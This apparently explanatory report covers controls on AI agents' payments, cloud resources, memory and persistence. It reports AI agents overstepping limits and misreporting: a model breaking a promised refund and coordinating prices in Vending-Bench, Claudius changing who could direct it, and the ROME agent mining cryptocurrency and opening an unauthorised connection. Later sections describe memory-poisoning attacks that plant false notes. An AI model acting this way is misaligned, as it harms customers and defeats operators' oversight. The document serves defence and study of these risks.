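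Copies and helpers raise the same problem as the four helpers that each held a $50 token. The main agent and all its copies and helpers must therefore reserve money from one ledger that no agent controls. Coinbase's spending controls run in the buyer's own software. *SpendControls* lists an optional setting for where that software stores its spending record, and the company running the agents should make sure that all copies use the same record. Coinbase offers these controls only for TypeScript, so an agent with payment software in Python needs a limit from another source.

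In *x402 agent spending controls*, the crypto custody company Fireblocks instead recommends giving each agent its own vault, holding only as much money as the agent should be able to spend, and capping its spending per period. Two people must approve any change to these rules. A compromised agent can't reach another agent's money, and an empty vault stops payments even if someone sets the cap wrongly. But five agents with $200 each still have $1,000 between them, so the company using them has to set a total for the group first.

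### KYC, and wallets outside it

Banks must check who their customers are, mainly to prevent money laundering and enforce sanctions. These checks are called "know your customer" (KYC) checks. A US bank, for instance, collects a new personal customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verifies their identity. For a company, it usually also asks who owns and controls the business. Payment firms that hold customers' money generally have similar duties.

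KYC checks identify the account holder, who may not be the one making a payment. When the website agent uses the company's card, the bank has checked the company but may not know that an agent exists. This is enough to trace the money to someone responsible, but it doesn't show whether the agent had permission to spend it.

Anyone can create a self-held wallet by generating a secret key on their own computer, without opening an account with a firm. Cloudflare explains that a buyer who uses x402 needs only a wallet, not an account or login. A program that holds the key can spend the wallet's money, whether or not the law allows an AI to own property.

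Coinbase's facilitator checks both the payer and the recipient against US sanctions lists, looks for signs of risk in the transaction, and refuses any payment that fails. A new wallet with no history may match nothing on a list, so passing these checks does not establish who the customer is. The checks also cover only payments that go through Coinbase's own facilitator. Anyone can run another, and Coinbase expects some private facilitators to add their own identity checks.

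Regulators mostly oversee self-held wallets through the firms that deal with them. In the European Union, a crypto firm must assess whether its customer controls a self-held wallet before completing a transfer of more than €1,000 between that wallet and the customer's account. A direct payment between two self-held wallets involves no such firm, so this check does not apply. A company that wants its agent to use x402 can avoid part of this problem by choosing a provider-managed wallet, so that the agent never holds the key.

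### Payment rules that apply to agents

General payment law already covers many purchases by agents, but it fits them awkwardly. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts, meaning transfers that another person starts without actual authority and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. A bank could argue that a customer who gave an agent access to an account must bear the cost of its mistakes. The customer could reply that the agent went beyond its instructions, and a signed mandate would help to prove what they were. The online shop couldn't rely on Regulation E in either case, because it pays from a business account.

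European Union law requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, meaning at least two independent proofs of identity. For remote payments, the authentication must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. The engineer's open mandate allowed the agent to spend up to $40 at either of two merchants, so she had not approved a specific amount or payee when she gave her fingerprint. If she approves the finished cart instead, the payment easily meets the rule, but the agent has to wait for her approval and can't buy anything while she is asleep.

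The AP2 specification doesn't establish who pays for a mistake or how disputes are handled. Its mandates and receipts are meant as evidence that payment networks can use to work out liability.

### Agents that run shops

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Under the part of its instructions that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agent, named Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It was also not to order "excessively" more than about 30 of each product. Software can enforce the balance limit, but the order limit leaves the model to decide what counts as excessive.

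The AI agent Claudius lost money, and Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, far below cost. Claudius showed poor business judgement but did not breach a spending limit. A limit on purchases can cap such losses but can't prevent them, because the loss occurs when the agent sells. Preventing them would require a different rule, such as a minimum price based on each item's cost.

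For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the article calls the effect of the AI executive mixed. In the same phase, Claudius proposed to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also treated a staff vote on the chief executive's name as the election of a real person to the job, and the project's supervisors had to take back control. Neither decision would have exceeded a $200 budget at the time, but the first would have broken the law and the second changed who could give the agent orders.

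In April 2026, Andon Labs extended the project by opening a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. It also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine business. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and tries to end a simulated year with as much money as possible. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The prompt told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. In one run, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it. In a variant with competing agents, it coordinated prices with its rivals.

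Opus 4.6 ran the simulated shop far better than Sonnet 3.7, but partly through conduct that a real company would have to forbid. A spending cap would not have detected the refund it promised a customer and didn't pay, because a cap limits only money going out. To detect that, the company would have to compare the agent's promises to customers with its payments. The results come from a simulation with an unusually aggressive instruction, so they don't show how often the model would do the same in a real shop.

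### Monitoring payments and income

The company should regularly compare its ledger with the mandates and with a bank statement or blockchain record, which the agent can't edit. For the photograph, the ledger should show one reservation for $35, and the bank statement should show one payment for $35. The AP2 payment receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate and an identifier for the payment, so software can match the payment to its mandate automatically.

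| What the comparison finds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A payment without a mandate | The agent bypassed the check, or someone else has the card |
| One mandate, two payments | A retry after an unclear reply, or reuse of the mandate |
| A reservation with no payment | The payment failed or is still pending |
| A payment larger than its reservation | A fee, a change in price or an error in units |

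This is harder with x402. According to an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, the basic specification defines three messages but no common record of a payment's stages. An auditor with only the receipts can't tell whether a refund followed a completed payment. x402 has an extension for signed offers and receipts, but Coinbase's software leaves it off by default, so a company that wants them has to turn it on before the first purchase.

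The first payment to a new payee should trigger an alert even if it is small, because an attacker who plants an instruction often needs the agent to send money somewhere it has never paid before. The company should also look for several payments to one payee just below the cap. Four payments of $45 under a $50 cap may be an ordinary instalment plan, but an engineer should check. Coinbase's controls can send a warning as total spending approaches its limit, which gives the engineer time to look before the agent runs out of money.

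Income is easy to overlook because budgets mostly cover spending. The website agent sells nothing, so its account should receive only refunds. An unexplained deposit may mean that the agent has started doing paid work for someone else, or that an outsider is paying it to do something. If the wallet's balance is the only spending limit, anyone who knows the wallet's address can also raise the agent's budget by sending money there. The ledger should therefore enforce the $200 limit whatever the balance, and add a refund back to the budget only when it matches an earlier payment.

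## Compute, accounts and other resources an agent obtains

The website agent's $200 budget limits how much it can spend on a server but not how it can use the server. The company therefore has to limit the resources themselves, and its cloud provider already offers some controls for this.

### Quotas, alarms and machine types

A quota caps how much of a resource a cloud account can hold at once. It will stop an agent that keeps renting servers by mistake, but the company running the agent has to check what the quota counts. AWS, Amazon's cloud, counts ordinary servers by their virtual processors and sets a separate quota for each region. A quota of eight processors could allow one large server or four small ones, so an agent that can use three regions with that quota could run twelve small ones. Everyone who uses the account shares its quota, so the company should give the agent its own account,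 without the right to request a higher quota.

A spending alarm is a weaker control than a quota. By default it only sends a message, and billing data arrives late. If an agent starts ten servers at $3 an hour each by mistake and the data is 12 hours behind, the agent will have spent $360 before the alarm can go off. The company can connect the alarm to a program that shuts servers down, but a quota works earlier because the provider can refuse the request for servers.

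The company can also list the machine types an agent may start, for example one small type in one region. This keeps the hourly price of each server low and rules out servers with graphics processors (GPUs), the expensive chips used to train AI models and mine some cryptocurrencies. The list doesn't limit the number of servers, so the company still needs the quota.

An engineer can test these limits in an afternoon by requesting a forbidden machine type, a forbidden region and one more processor than the limit allows. She should send the requests straight to the provider with the agent's credential, because a refusal of requests sent through the harness may come from the harness and show nothing about the provider's settings.

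### The identity attached to a new machine

A server often needs access to other cloud services, such as file storage. Engineers usually attach an identity to the server instead of copying a key onto it. AWS calls this identity a role, and Google Cloud calls it a service account. Programs on the server can then obtain short-lived credentials with that identity's rights.

This makes the right to create servers more powerful than it looks. If it included the right to attach any identity, the website agent could start a server with an administrator's role and run programs as an administrator. Zhu and Wang point out that both providers therefore require a separate permission to attach an identity. On AWS, the agent needs permission to pass the particular role to the server, and on Google Cloud, it needs permission to impersonate the service account.

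The AWS permission for the website agent could look like this:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "iam:PassRole",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/website-test"
}
```

The last line names the company's account and the only role that the agent may attach. AWS checks the role's name but not whether its rights suit the task. If an engineer later gives `website-test` access to the orders database for some other job, the agent's next server will have that access too. The agent's permission and request will be the same as before, so checking the request won't reveal the added access.

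### Six steps from request to use

Zhu and Wang deal with this problem by having software examine what the provider actually delivered before the agent can use a new resource. In their system, the $5-a-day server that passed the envelope check on day 10 would go through six steps.

1. **Propose.** The agent requests the server. The software checks the provider, the purpose and the expected result, and records the request under a key that stays the same if anyone retries it.
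2. **Reserve.** The ledger sets aside $100 for the twenty days.
3. **Dispatch.** The software saves the request and then sends it. After a crash it can resend the same request, and the provider can recognise the key and avoid creating a second server.
4. **Quarantine.** The provider creates the server. A broker, a program that stands between the agent and the provider, keeps the login details in a vault and gives the agent nothing it can use.
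5. **Resolve.** Another program, the resolver, asks the provider how it has configured the server, including its identity, network access and storage. It translates the answer into a list of what the server allows.
6. **Activate.** The software adds the server to the agent's holdings and evaluates the envelope for the result. If the result is within the limits, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker.

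If the resolver can't establish at least an upper limit on what the server allows, the server stays in quarantine. A server that arrives after the software has stopped waiting also goes into quarantine and has to pass the remaining steps.

The software repeats the check at activation because somebody may have changed the role since the fifth step. Each later use of the server also needs a single-use permit, which the broker checks again as the action takes effect. If the company withdraws the agent's authority on day 12, the agent still has the handle, but it stops working.

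Zhu and Wang prove that checking the order isn't enough to determine whether the delivered server is allowed. Let *z* stand for everything in the transaction: who asked, the price, the order, the authorisation and the receipt. Suppose the provider could deliver either server *x*₁, with read access, or server *x*₂, with administrator rights, and *z* would be the same for both. The envelope allows *x*₁ but not *x*₂. A check that depends only on *z* must give the same answer for both, so it either accepts *x*₂ or wrongly refuses *x*₁. To distinguish them, the software needs evidence about the delivered server or a guarantee from the provider of the maximum permissions the server could have.

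### Three cases that a payment check would miss

In the first case, the task allows an agent to spend $20 on one isolated server with read-only access. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the server comes with an administrator credential and can act on outside networks. The resolver detects this in the provider's settings, and the software refuses to activate the server. The company has still paid for a server that its agent can't use. Somebody has to cancel the server, or give it an identity with fewer permissions and run the check again.

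In the second case, there are four free workers under four aliases, and the envelope allows one. The first worker passes. For the second, the software traces the alias to the same controller and finds that activation would bring the holdings to two, so that worker remains in quarantine, as do the third and fourth. Requesting two workers at once doesn't get around the limit, because each activation changes the version number of the agent's holdings, and the software must check any other pending request against the new version. A ledger must reserve money in one step for the same reason.

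The workers must not be able to run while they wait. For a cloud server, Zhu and Wang suggest creating it switched off or without a network route, or placing a gateway in front of it.

The third case begins with a refund. Suppose the agent may spend $20 and hold one active key to a paid service.

| Event | Budget left | Active keys | In quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $20 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent buys a key for $20 | $0 | 1 | 0 |
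| The seller refunds the $20 | $20 | 1 | 0 |
| The agent buys a second key for $20 | $0 | 1 | 1 |

The refund restores the money but leaves the first key working. A system that checked only the budget would let the agent have two keys, and a third after another refund. Zhu and Wang avoid this by recording payment, delivery and authority separately. The first key counts against the limit until reliable evidence shows that it no longer works. The agent's statement that it deleted the key is not enough, since a copy may exist elsewhere.

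### How far the evidence goes

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 traces, or recorded sequences of events, covering paid services, service quotas, computing environments, credentials and child agents. The system accepted all 20 harmless traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 at activation, five during delivery and ten at the moment of use. A separately written program reached the same verdicts and also detected all 89 records that the researchers had deliberately altered.

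In a second experiment, real components of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, sent requests to test programs on the same computer. The researchers then passed 18 of these requests to a system that creates Docker containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Six of the unsafe cases stopped before the system created a container, and eight stopped with the container created but not started. In the other two, the system allowed one authorised start and refused an attempt to reuse its permit.

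These tests check whether the software follows its design. Zhu and Wang chose the unsafe cases and registered in advance where the system should reject each one. The tests used no language model to choose actions, no cloud provider and no real payments. The result of 40 out of 40 therefore doesn't show what share of real attacks the design would stop. Zhu and Wang don't claim that it does, and they base their general claims on mathematical proofs.

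Complete mediation, which means that nothing may bypass the broker, is the hardest of the proofs' assumptions to meet. The tested set-up does not cover requests from a general-purpose command line, direct network access or an unregistered tool server. Coding agents normally have a command line, which a company would first have to confine so that the agent could reach the cloud provider only through the broker.

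The provider's evidence also has to be authentic and complete enough. If the provider reports a read-only role when the server has an administrator role, the resolver will produce the wrong list and the software will activate the server. The proofs require the system to accept a permit and carry out the action as one inseparable step. The container experiment checked the permit just before sending the start command, so it didn't establish this property inside Docker itself.

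Much of the necessary evidence is not yet available in a standard form. Zhu and Wang looked for 39 facts in each of 32 excerpts from four agent protocols, including AP2 and MCP, and from a benchmark on autonomous replication. In 1,230 of the 1,248 cases, the fact was unavailable from the excerpt. This is not a defect in the protocols, which serve other purposes, but someone has to write and maintain a resolver for each provider to obtain the missing facts. The calculations took about two milliseconds for a typical complete trace, excluding storage, network and provider time.

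A small company could still apply the main idea by having its own program create the website agent's servers without a network route, read back the role and network settings, and open access only if they match the order. This wouldn't provide the proven guarantees, but it would catch the administrator role in the first case.

### Identity checks by compute providers

These controls protect only the accounts a company manages. If an agent or a person opens an account elsewhere, the new provider has to decide whom to serve. Some researchers have therefore proposed that compute providers run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do.

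Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government set up a scheme requiring compute providers to know who their customers are. The scheme would use a compute threshold, adjusted over time, to capture the development of high-risk frontier models while burdening other customers as little as possible. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would build up the staff and expertise to run the scheme with industry, and would seek similar rules abroad.

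A compute threshold set to catch the training of very powerful models would not cover an agent that rents one small server, or most of the servers on which someone might run copies of an agent. Checking every customer would cover these cases but cost much more. Like a bank's check, it would also identify only the account holder and would not show whether an agent had permission to act.

On 29 January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that rent out basic computing power and storage, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). These companies would have to track the identities of all customers, verify the identities of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same (Crowell & Moring, *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*). The checks would also cover beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade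 Compliance Flash*, 2024).

Providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could restrict or prohibit access to US services. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) notes that it could also grant exemptions and set conditions for particular foreign jurisdictions. Providers would have a year after a final rule to set up their identification programmes, according to Mondaq.

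The rule is not in force. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau responsible for it, took public comments until 29 April 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although AGORA's summary is based on a March 2025 copy of the rule. The legal basis has also weakened. The National Law Review traces the proposal to executive orders that President Trump issued in January 2021 and President Biden issued in October 2023, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

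### What a provider can see, and the objections

A provider can learn a good deal about what a customer is doing without opening the customer's files. To run the service and send a bill, it needs to know who pays, which machines they use, how many, where and for how long. It can usually also measure how busy the processors are, how much data goes in and out, and which addresses the data goes to or comes from. Thousands of linked GPUs running at full load for weeks suggest that someone is training a large model. A few GPUs with irregular bursts of work look more like a service that answers users' requests.

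However, the provider can't tell what a program is for. An agent that rents a server for a test looks the same as one that rents it without permission, because the difference is in the company's instructions. The provider could distinguish them only if the company told it what the agent was allowed to rent, for example by setting quotas or restricting machine types.

Privacy is one objection to KYC for compute. Providers would have to collect identity documents from many harmless customers, and thieves could steal the documents. Usage records are sensitive even if they don't include customers' files, since they can reveal that a company has started training a new model. Setting a high threshold for identity checks and keeping records with the provider would reduce the problem, but a high threshold would also weaken the scheme.

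A customer can divide a large job among accounts that each stay below the threshold, just as an agent can split a purchase to stay under a cap on each payment. To add up usage across the accounts, the provider must know that they have the same owner, but it may not have verified who owns accounts below the threshold. Adding up usage across different providers is harder still, because they would have to share customer records.

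Resellers buy computing power in bulk and rent it out under their own names, so the provider may know only the reseller. The US proposal would make providers responsible for their foreign resellers' identification programmes, but a provider can't easily confirm that a reseller abroad checks its customers properly. The rule wouldn't apply to providers outside the United States, so customers could use them to avoid the checks, while US providers would bear the cost. Egan and Heim's call for international alignment addresses this problem but depends on other governments.

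The case for using know-your-customer (KYC) checks to limit agents is strongest when no company is responsible for the account. An agent that controls its own wallet may be able to pay a provider that doesn't check identity, leaving no one accountable for what it rents. Universal checks would prevent this, but they would have to cover small purchases, which the threshold in Egan and Heim's proposal deliberately excludes.

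### The ROME case

An agent can also misuse computing power it has already been given. The best-known account of this is in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on the open model ROME by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, on tasks that involved writing and running code in sandboxes.

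Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then compared the alert times with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

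A research team concluded that its agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and that in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The agent's tasks did not request or require either action. A quota would not have prevented the mining, because the team had already obtained the GPUs for a legitimate purpose. Nor would a check on new acquisitions, since the agent acquired nothing new.

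The main change the researchers describe is to the training data. They collected examples of unsafe behaviour and built a system that places traps in ordinary tasks, such as a malicious file in a code project. They then trained the model further on examples of an agent completing these tasks safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that they also imposed tighter restrictions on the model. Such training may make the behaviour less common, but it can't guarantee that a future run will stay within its sandbox. *Let It Flow* describes network rules for each sandbox, so either these rules were not in force at the time or they did not stop the traffic.

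The account still relies on what the team itself reported. It attracted little notice until March 2026, when the head of another AI company pointed out the passage in a post on X. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that Alibaba, the research teams and the lead author, Weixun Wang, did not immediately respond to questions. The OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, but its summary is AI-generated and adds no independent investigation.

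A reader who replied to sfv in *sfv's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, suggested another explanation, that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. This reader argued that the unauthorised connection would be of little use to an agent already inside Alibaba's cloud but very useful to an outside attacker. The agent would still have started the mining program, so this explanation also fits the match in time between tool calls and traffic. Only the full records could show whether the agent wrote the mining code itself or downloaded something that contained it.

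It is also uncertain which model was responsible. News reports name ROME, and the researchers refer to reinforcement learning. But the paper describes the incident while discussing how training data was prepared, and stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude, had produced some of that data by working in sandboxes.

The agent's motive is even less clear. The Block infers that the agent decided more computing power and money would help with its tasks. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of tool use during training, but they don't show any reasoning by the agent that supports this. The case is therefore weak evidence for the theory that agents seek resources as a means to other goals. It better supports monitoring what an agent's machines do, because a hidden program, an intruder and an agent with its own plan would all have caused the same alerts.

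### Comparing inventory, load and bills

The company can find unapproved resources by comparing the provider's inventory with its own record of approved requests. For the website agent, a program would list every server, disk, key and scheduled job in the agent's cloud account each morning. The list must include regions the agent is not supposed to use, because a forgotten server is most likely to go unnoticed there. The program should match items by the identifier the provider assigned at delivery rather than by name or label, since an agent that can edit labels could give two servers the same one.

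The program should compare the server's role and network settings as well as its identifier, because the role or settings may have changed after approval. If the approved server had the role `website-test` and now has another, an engineer should find out who changed the role before the agent's next session.

The inventory covers only accounts the company knows about. To find others, the company can search the agent's mailbox for registration messages and the proxy's log for connections to unfamiliar providers. These may be the only signs of a free account, since it does not appear in the payment records.

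Load can reveal misuse of an approved machine. Suppose the website agent's server runs tests for about an hour each night. Its processors should be busy roughly 4% of the time. If they are busy all day, the company should find out why, though the cause may only be a test that never finished. Load is less useful for checking machines that are always busy, such as GPUs in a training cluster, which may run at full load whether they are training a model or mining cryptocurrency. The company could instead compare the work completed with the hours used, and investigate if the same GPUs suddenly complete fewer training steps per hour. Network traffic can give an earlier warning, as it did in the ROME case.

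The company can also calculate the expected bill. If the $5-a-day server started at the end of day 10, it should have cost $50 by the end of day 20. If the bill is $58, the extra $8 could be for storage, data transfer or a second, cheaper server elsewhere. An alarm set at the $200 limit would not have gone off.

To explain an unexpected server or charge, an engineer needs to connect it to something the agent did. The harness should record the time of every tool call, using the same clock as the cloud provider's logs, and store the record where the agent can't change it. The ROME team could trace the firewall's alerts to particular episodes because it had kept records of the agent's tool calls. If it had kept only the final result of each task, the team would have known that a training server was mining, but not which run had started it.

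## What outlasts a session, and how to end it

Under the website agent's envelope, nothing may remain active after day 30. Closing the program that runs the agent is not enough, because servers, scheduled jobs and keys keep working without it. An agent can persist through four carriers, and different people control each one.

| Carrier | What creates it | Who can list it | Who can delete it | What a ban would cost |
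|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The model saves a note, or the harness summarises a session | Whoever runs the memory store | The same party, though backups may keep a copy | The agent starts from nothing every night |
| Scheduled and running jobs | A tool call, or a program that the agent started | The operator of each machine, queue or service | The same operator | No nightly run, and no test longer than a session |
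| Accounts and keys | A registration, or a request for a new key | The service that issued them, and the company if it knows of the account | The account's owner or the service | Somebody has to sign in for every session |
| Copies of the agent or of model weights | Copying files to another machine | Whoever controls that machine | Whoever controls that machine | No backups, and no second copy for busy nights |

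Banning memory can cause harm. The coding assistant that sent the same passwords to an outside service in ten sessions might have stopped after the first if it had kept a note about the file. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, which reported the case, told TechRadar that agents don't retain rules between sessions. Most companies will therefore want to limit what carries over between sessions and make sure it ends.

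### How notes get into memory and come back

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which a note reaches an agent's long-term memory:

- Somebody, or some text, tells the agent to remember something.
- A standing instruction in the system prompt tells the model to save whatever seems relevant.
- The harness has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long or is ending.
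- The agent turns a task it has finished into a reusable procedure.

Only a direct instruction fixes the content of the note. In the other cases, the model decides what to keep.

Harnesses also differ in how they retrieve notes. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Other systems retrieve the notes closest in meaning to the user's request.

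This gives an outsider's text a route into later sessions. Let *M* be the stored notes, *U* everything the agent reads in one session, and *W* the step that writes notes. After the session, the store is

*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*).

In a later session with new input *U′*, the recall step *R* selects some notes and the model *G* produces its output:

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)).

Suppose someone falsely writes in a bug report on day 12 that the shop's test mailbox has moved to an outside address, and the agent saves this as a fact. On day 20 the report is no longer in the agent's input, but the agent may still send test messages to that address.

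### An experiment with planted notes

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured how often an assistant stores such a note in *Hidden in Memory*. They built 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false note for the assistant to store. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, legal filings and code. The note concerned how the assistant talks or what it believes in 500 pairs, and actions such as using tools in the other 200. An automated search produced wording that worked across many documents.

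The researchers tested six models from 2026. In one set-up the model wrote its own notes, and in the other a separate memory manager wrote them. They then took 400 of the false notes, removed the documents and started new sessions, half of them with a request related to the note. A language model judged the results. These are the rates for notes about actions, with the last two columns covering related requests only:

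| Model | Stored when the model writes | Stored when a manager writes | Recalled later | Acted on, once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

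A planted note does harm only if it passes all three stages, so the overall chance is roughly the product of the three rates. With a memory manager, that is 0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 3%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 63%, for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates from 3% to 66% for these cases. Almost all of the difference between the models comes from the writing stage. Even Claude acted on a false note 60% of the time once it was in memory and came up.

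These rates are for a determined attacker. A simpler attack from earlier research planted at most 3% of the action notes in the two GPT models and Claude when they wrote their own notes, though it planted 37% to 60% in the other three. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so this shows that the method can work on real products, but not how often. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an older study's success rate of over 95% came largely from idealised conditions.

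Whether planted text affects later sessions depends on the design of the agent's memory as well as the model. Dash and colleagues ran Hermes and OpenClaw on the same model and found that planted text reached memory in 67% of cases on Hermes and 34% on OpenClaw. Of the planted text that reached memory, 65% influenced a later session on Hermes and 17% did on OpenClaw. Hermes saves notes more readily and loads them without a search, which also makes it more useful for long tasks.

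### Defending the notes file

Warning a model to be careful helps some models much more than others. An automatically refined warning that Pulipaka and colleagues put in the system prompt cut the share of stored notes about behaviour to 6.2% on Kimi K2.6, but the share rose to 64.6% when they adapted the attack to the warning. Filters often miss planted text that contains no command. The best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of the texts with recognisable patterns, but only 43% of those that read like ordinary facts.

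A more dependable defence is to record where each note came from. The harness must store the source, session and date when the agent writes the note, because once the agent has rephrased a customer's claim, it looks like the agent's own observation. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) cites a machine-checked proof that defences based on a note's content or ancestry are unsound if an attacker can disguise the origin this way, and that fixing the origin at the time of writing is necessary.

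The software can then use the origin to limit how far it trusts a note. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) combines two scores:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content).

A confidently worded note might score 0.9 out of 1 for its content, but if it came from an unknown customer with a score of 0.2, its trust stays at 0.2. The same limit applies to notes derived from it. *MemLineage* (2026) lets the agent recall doubtful notes but blocks sensitive actions based on them. The website agent could use a customer's report to find a broken page, but not to choose who receives an email. This extends CaMeL's data tagging from one run to many sessions.

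Recording where each note came from also makes it easier to remove false ones. *memorywire* (2026), which defines a common format for memory operations, reports a test of seven cleanup procedures on 30 planted entries. The score depended on how many planted entries disappeared, how many useful notes survived and whether the planted entries came back. Doing nothing and deleting everything both scored zero. Deleting all notes from untrusted sources did best, at 0.64, while content detectors scored 0.036. Even the best procedure fell well short of 1, so it is better to keep false notes out than to rely on removing them later.

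Having a person review notes before they are stored can do that. New notes wait in a separate file, each with its source beside it, until the shop's engineer accepts them. She can probably read five notes carefully each morning, but fifty would bring back approval fatigue. The company could limit the review to notes from outsiders and notes that mention addresses, payments or permissions. She will still accept a false claim if she has no reason to doubt it.

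Separating notes by task limits how far a false note spreads. A note from a bug report would load only when the agent repairs the site, not when it pays for a server. The benefit is greatest in a harness that loads every note, because a memory manager already leaves out most unrelated ones. In the experiment by Pulipaka and colleagues, the manager recalled between 13% and 18% of the action notes when the request was unrelated to them. Separation does not stop a false note from affecting the task it belongs to.

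A note with an expiry date disappears unless somebody renews it, which limits how long a false note can do damage. True notes expire too, including warnings such as "this file contains passwords". The company should therefore keep lasting rules in its policy, which doesn't expire and which the agent can't edit.

### Leases, and the delay before access ends

Access can expire too. A lease is access that ends at a set time unless someone renews it, so unlike a permanent key, it stops working even if everyone forgets about it.

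Leases are particularly useful where a service checks tokens itself, without contacting the issuer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) points out that such tokens are extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. The service could ask the issuer about every request, but this slows each one down. As a compromise, the paper suggests short lifetimes, such as five minutes. The agent then has to fetch a new token whenever the old one expires, and the issuer can refuse.

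Suppose the issuer creates a token at time *t* with lifetime *L*, and the company orders a shutdown at a later time *s*, before the token expires. The service accepts the token until *t* + *L*, so the agent keeps its access for

*t* + *L* − *s* ≤ *L*.

The delay is longest when a token is issued just before the order. If the order comes at a random moment between renewals, the average delay is *L*/2.

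| | 15-minute token | Key that never expires |
|---|---|---|
| Longest use after a shutdown order | 15 minutes | Until someone revokes the key |
| Emails at one every ten seconds | Up to 90 | No limit |
| Renewals in 30 days | 2,880 | None |
| The issuer is offline for an hour | The agent loses access | The agent keeps working |
| Everyone forgets the agent | Access ends, unless renewal is automatic | Access continues |

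Automatic renewal removes most of the benefit of short-lived tokens. If the harness can keep getting a new token every 15 minutes indefinitely, the agent in effect has a permanent key. Renewal should depend on a record that the task is still open and that a named person is responsible for it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends limiting the number of times a token can be used, because a fast agent can do a lot in a few minutes. A token good for 20 emails allows no more than 20, however late it is revoked, provided that the service counts them. The same paper calls revocation largely unsolved where agents have passed offline tokens down a chain. Expiry still works there if later holders can't extend it, as with the macaroon that the website agent gave its helper.

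### What the agent's lease does not end

Suppose that on day 29 the website agent uses a 15-minute token to create a cloud key and a scheduled job that uses the key. The key and the job continue after the token expires. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that each of the usual signs of a shutdown proves little.

| What the company observes | What may still happen |
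|---|---|
| A service has acknowledged a cancellation | Work already under way, or passed on to helpers, finishes |
| The agent's program has exited | Remote jobs, queued messages and keys remain active |
| The issuer has revoked a token | Keys created with the token, and requests already accepted, still work |

The remedy is to give everything the agent creates a lease that expires, as the last clause of the website agent's envelope already requires. The lease's end date has to come from the task, because if it came from the token, every server would stop after 15 minutes.

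Many services don't let customers set an end date for an account or a key. In that case, the company's own software has to record an end date when the item is created and delete the item on that date. This software needs its own credential and must run where the agent can't change it. If it fails, the item stays indefinitely, so the company should set an alert for any item past its end date.

### Shutting down the website agent on day 30

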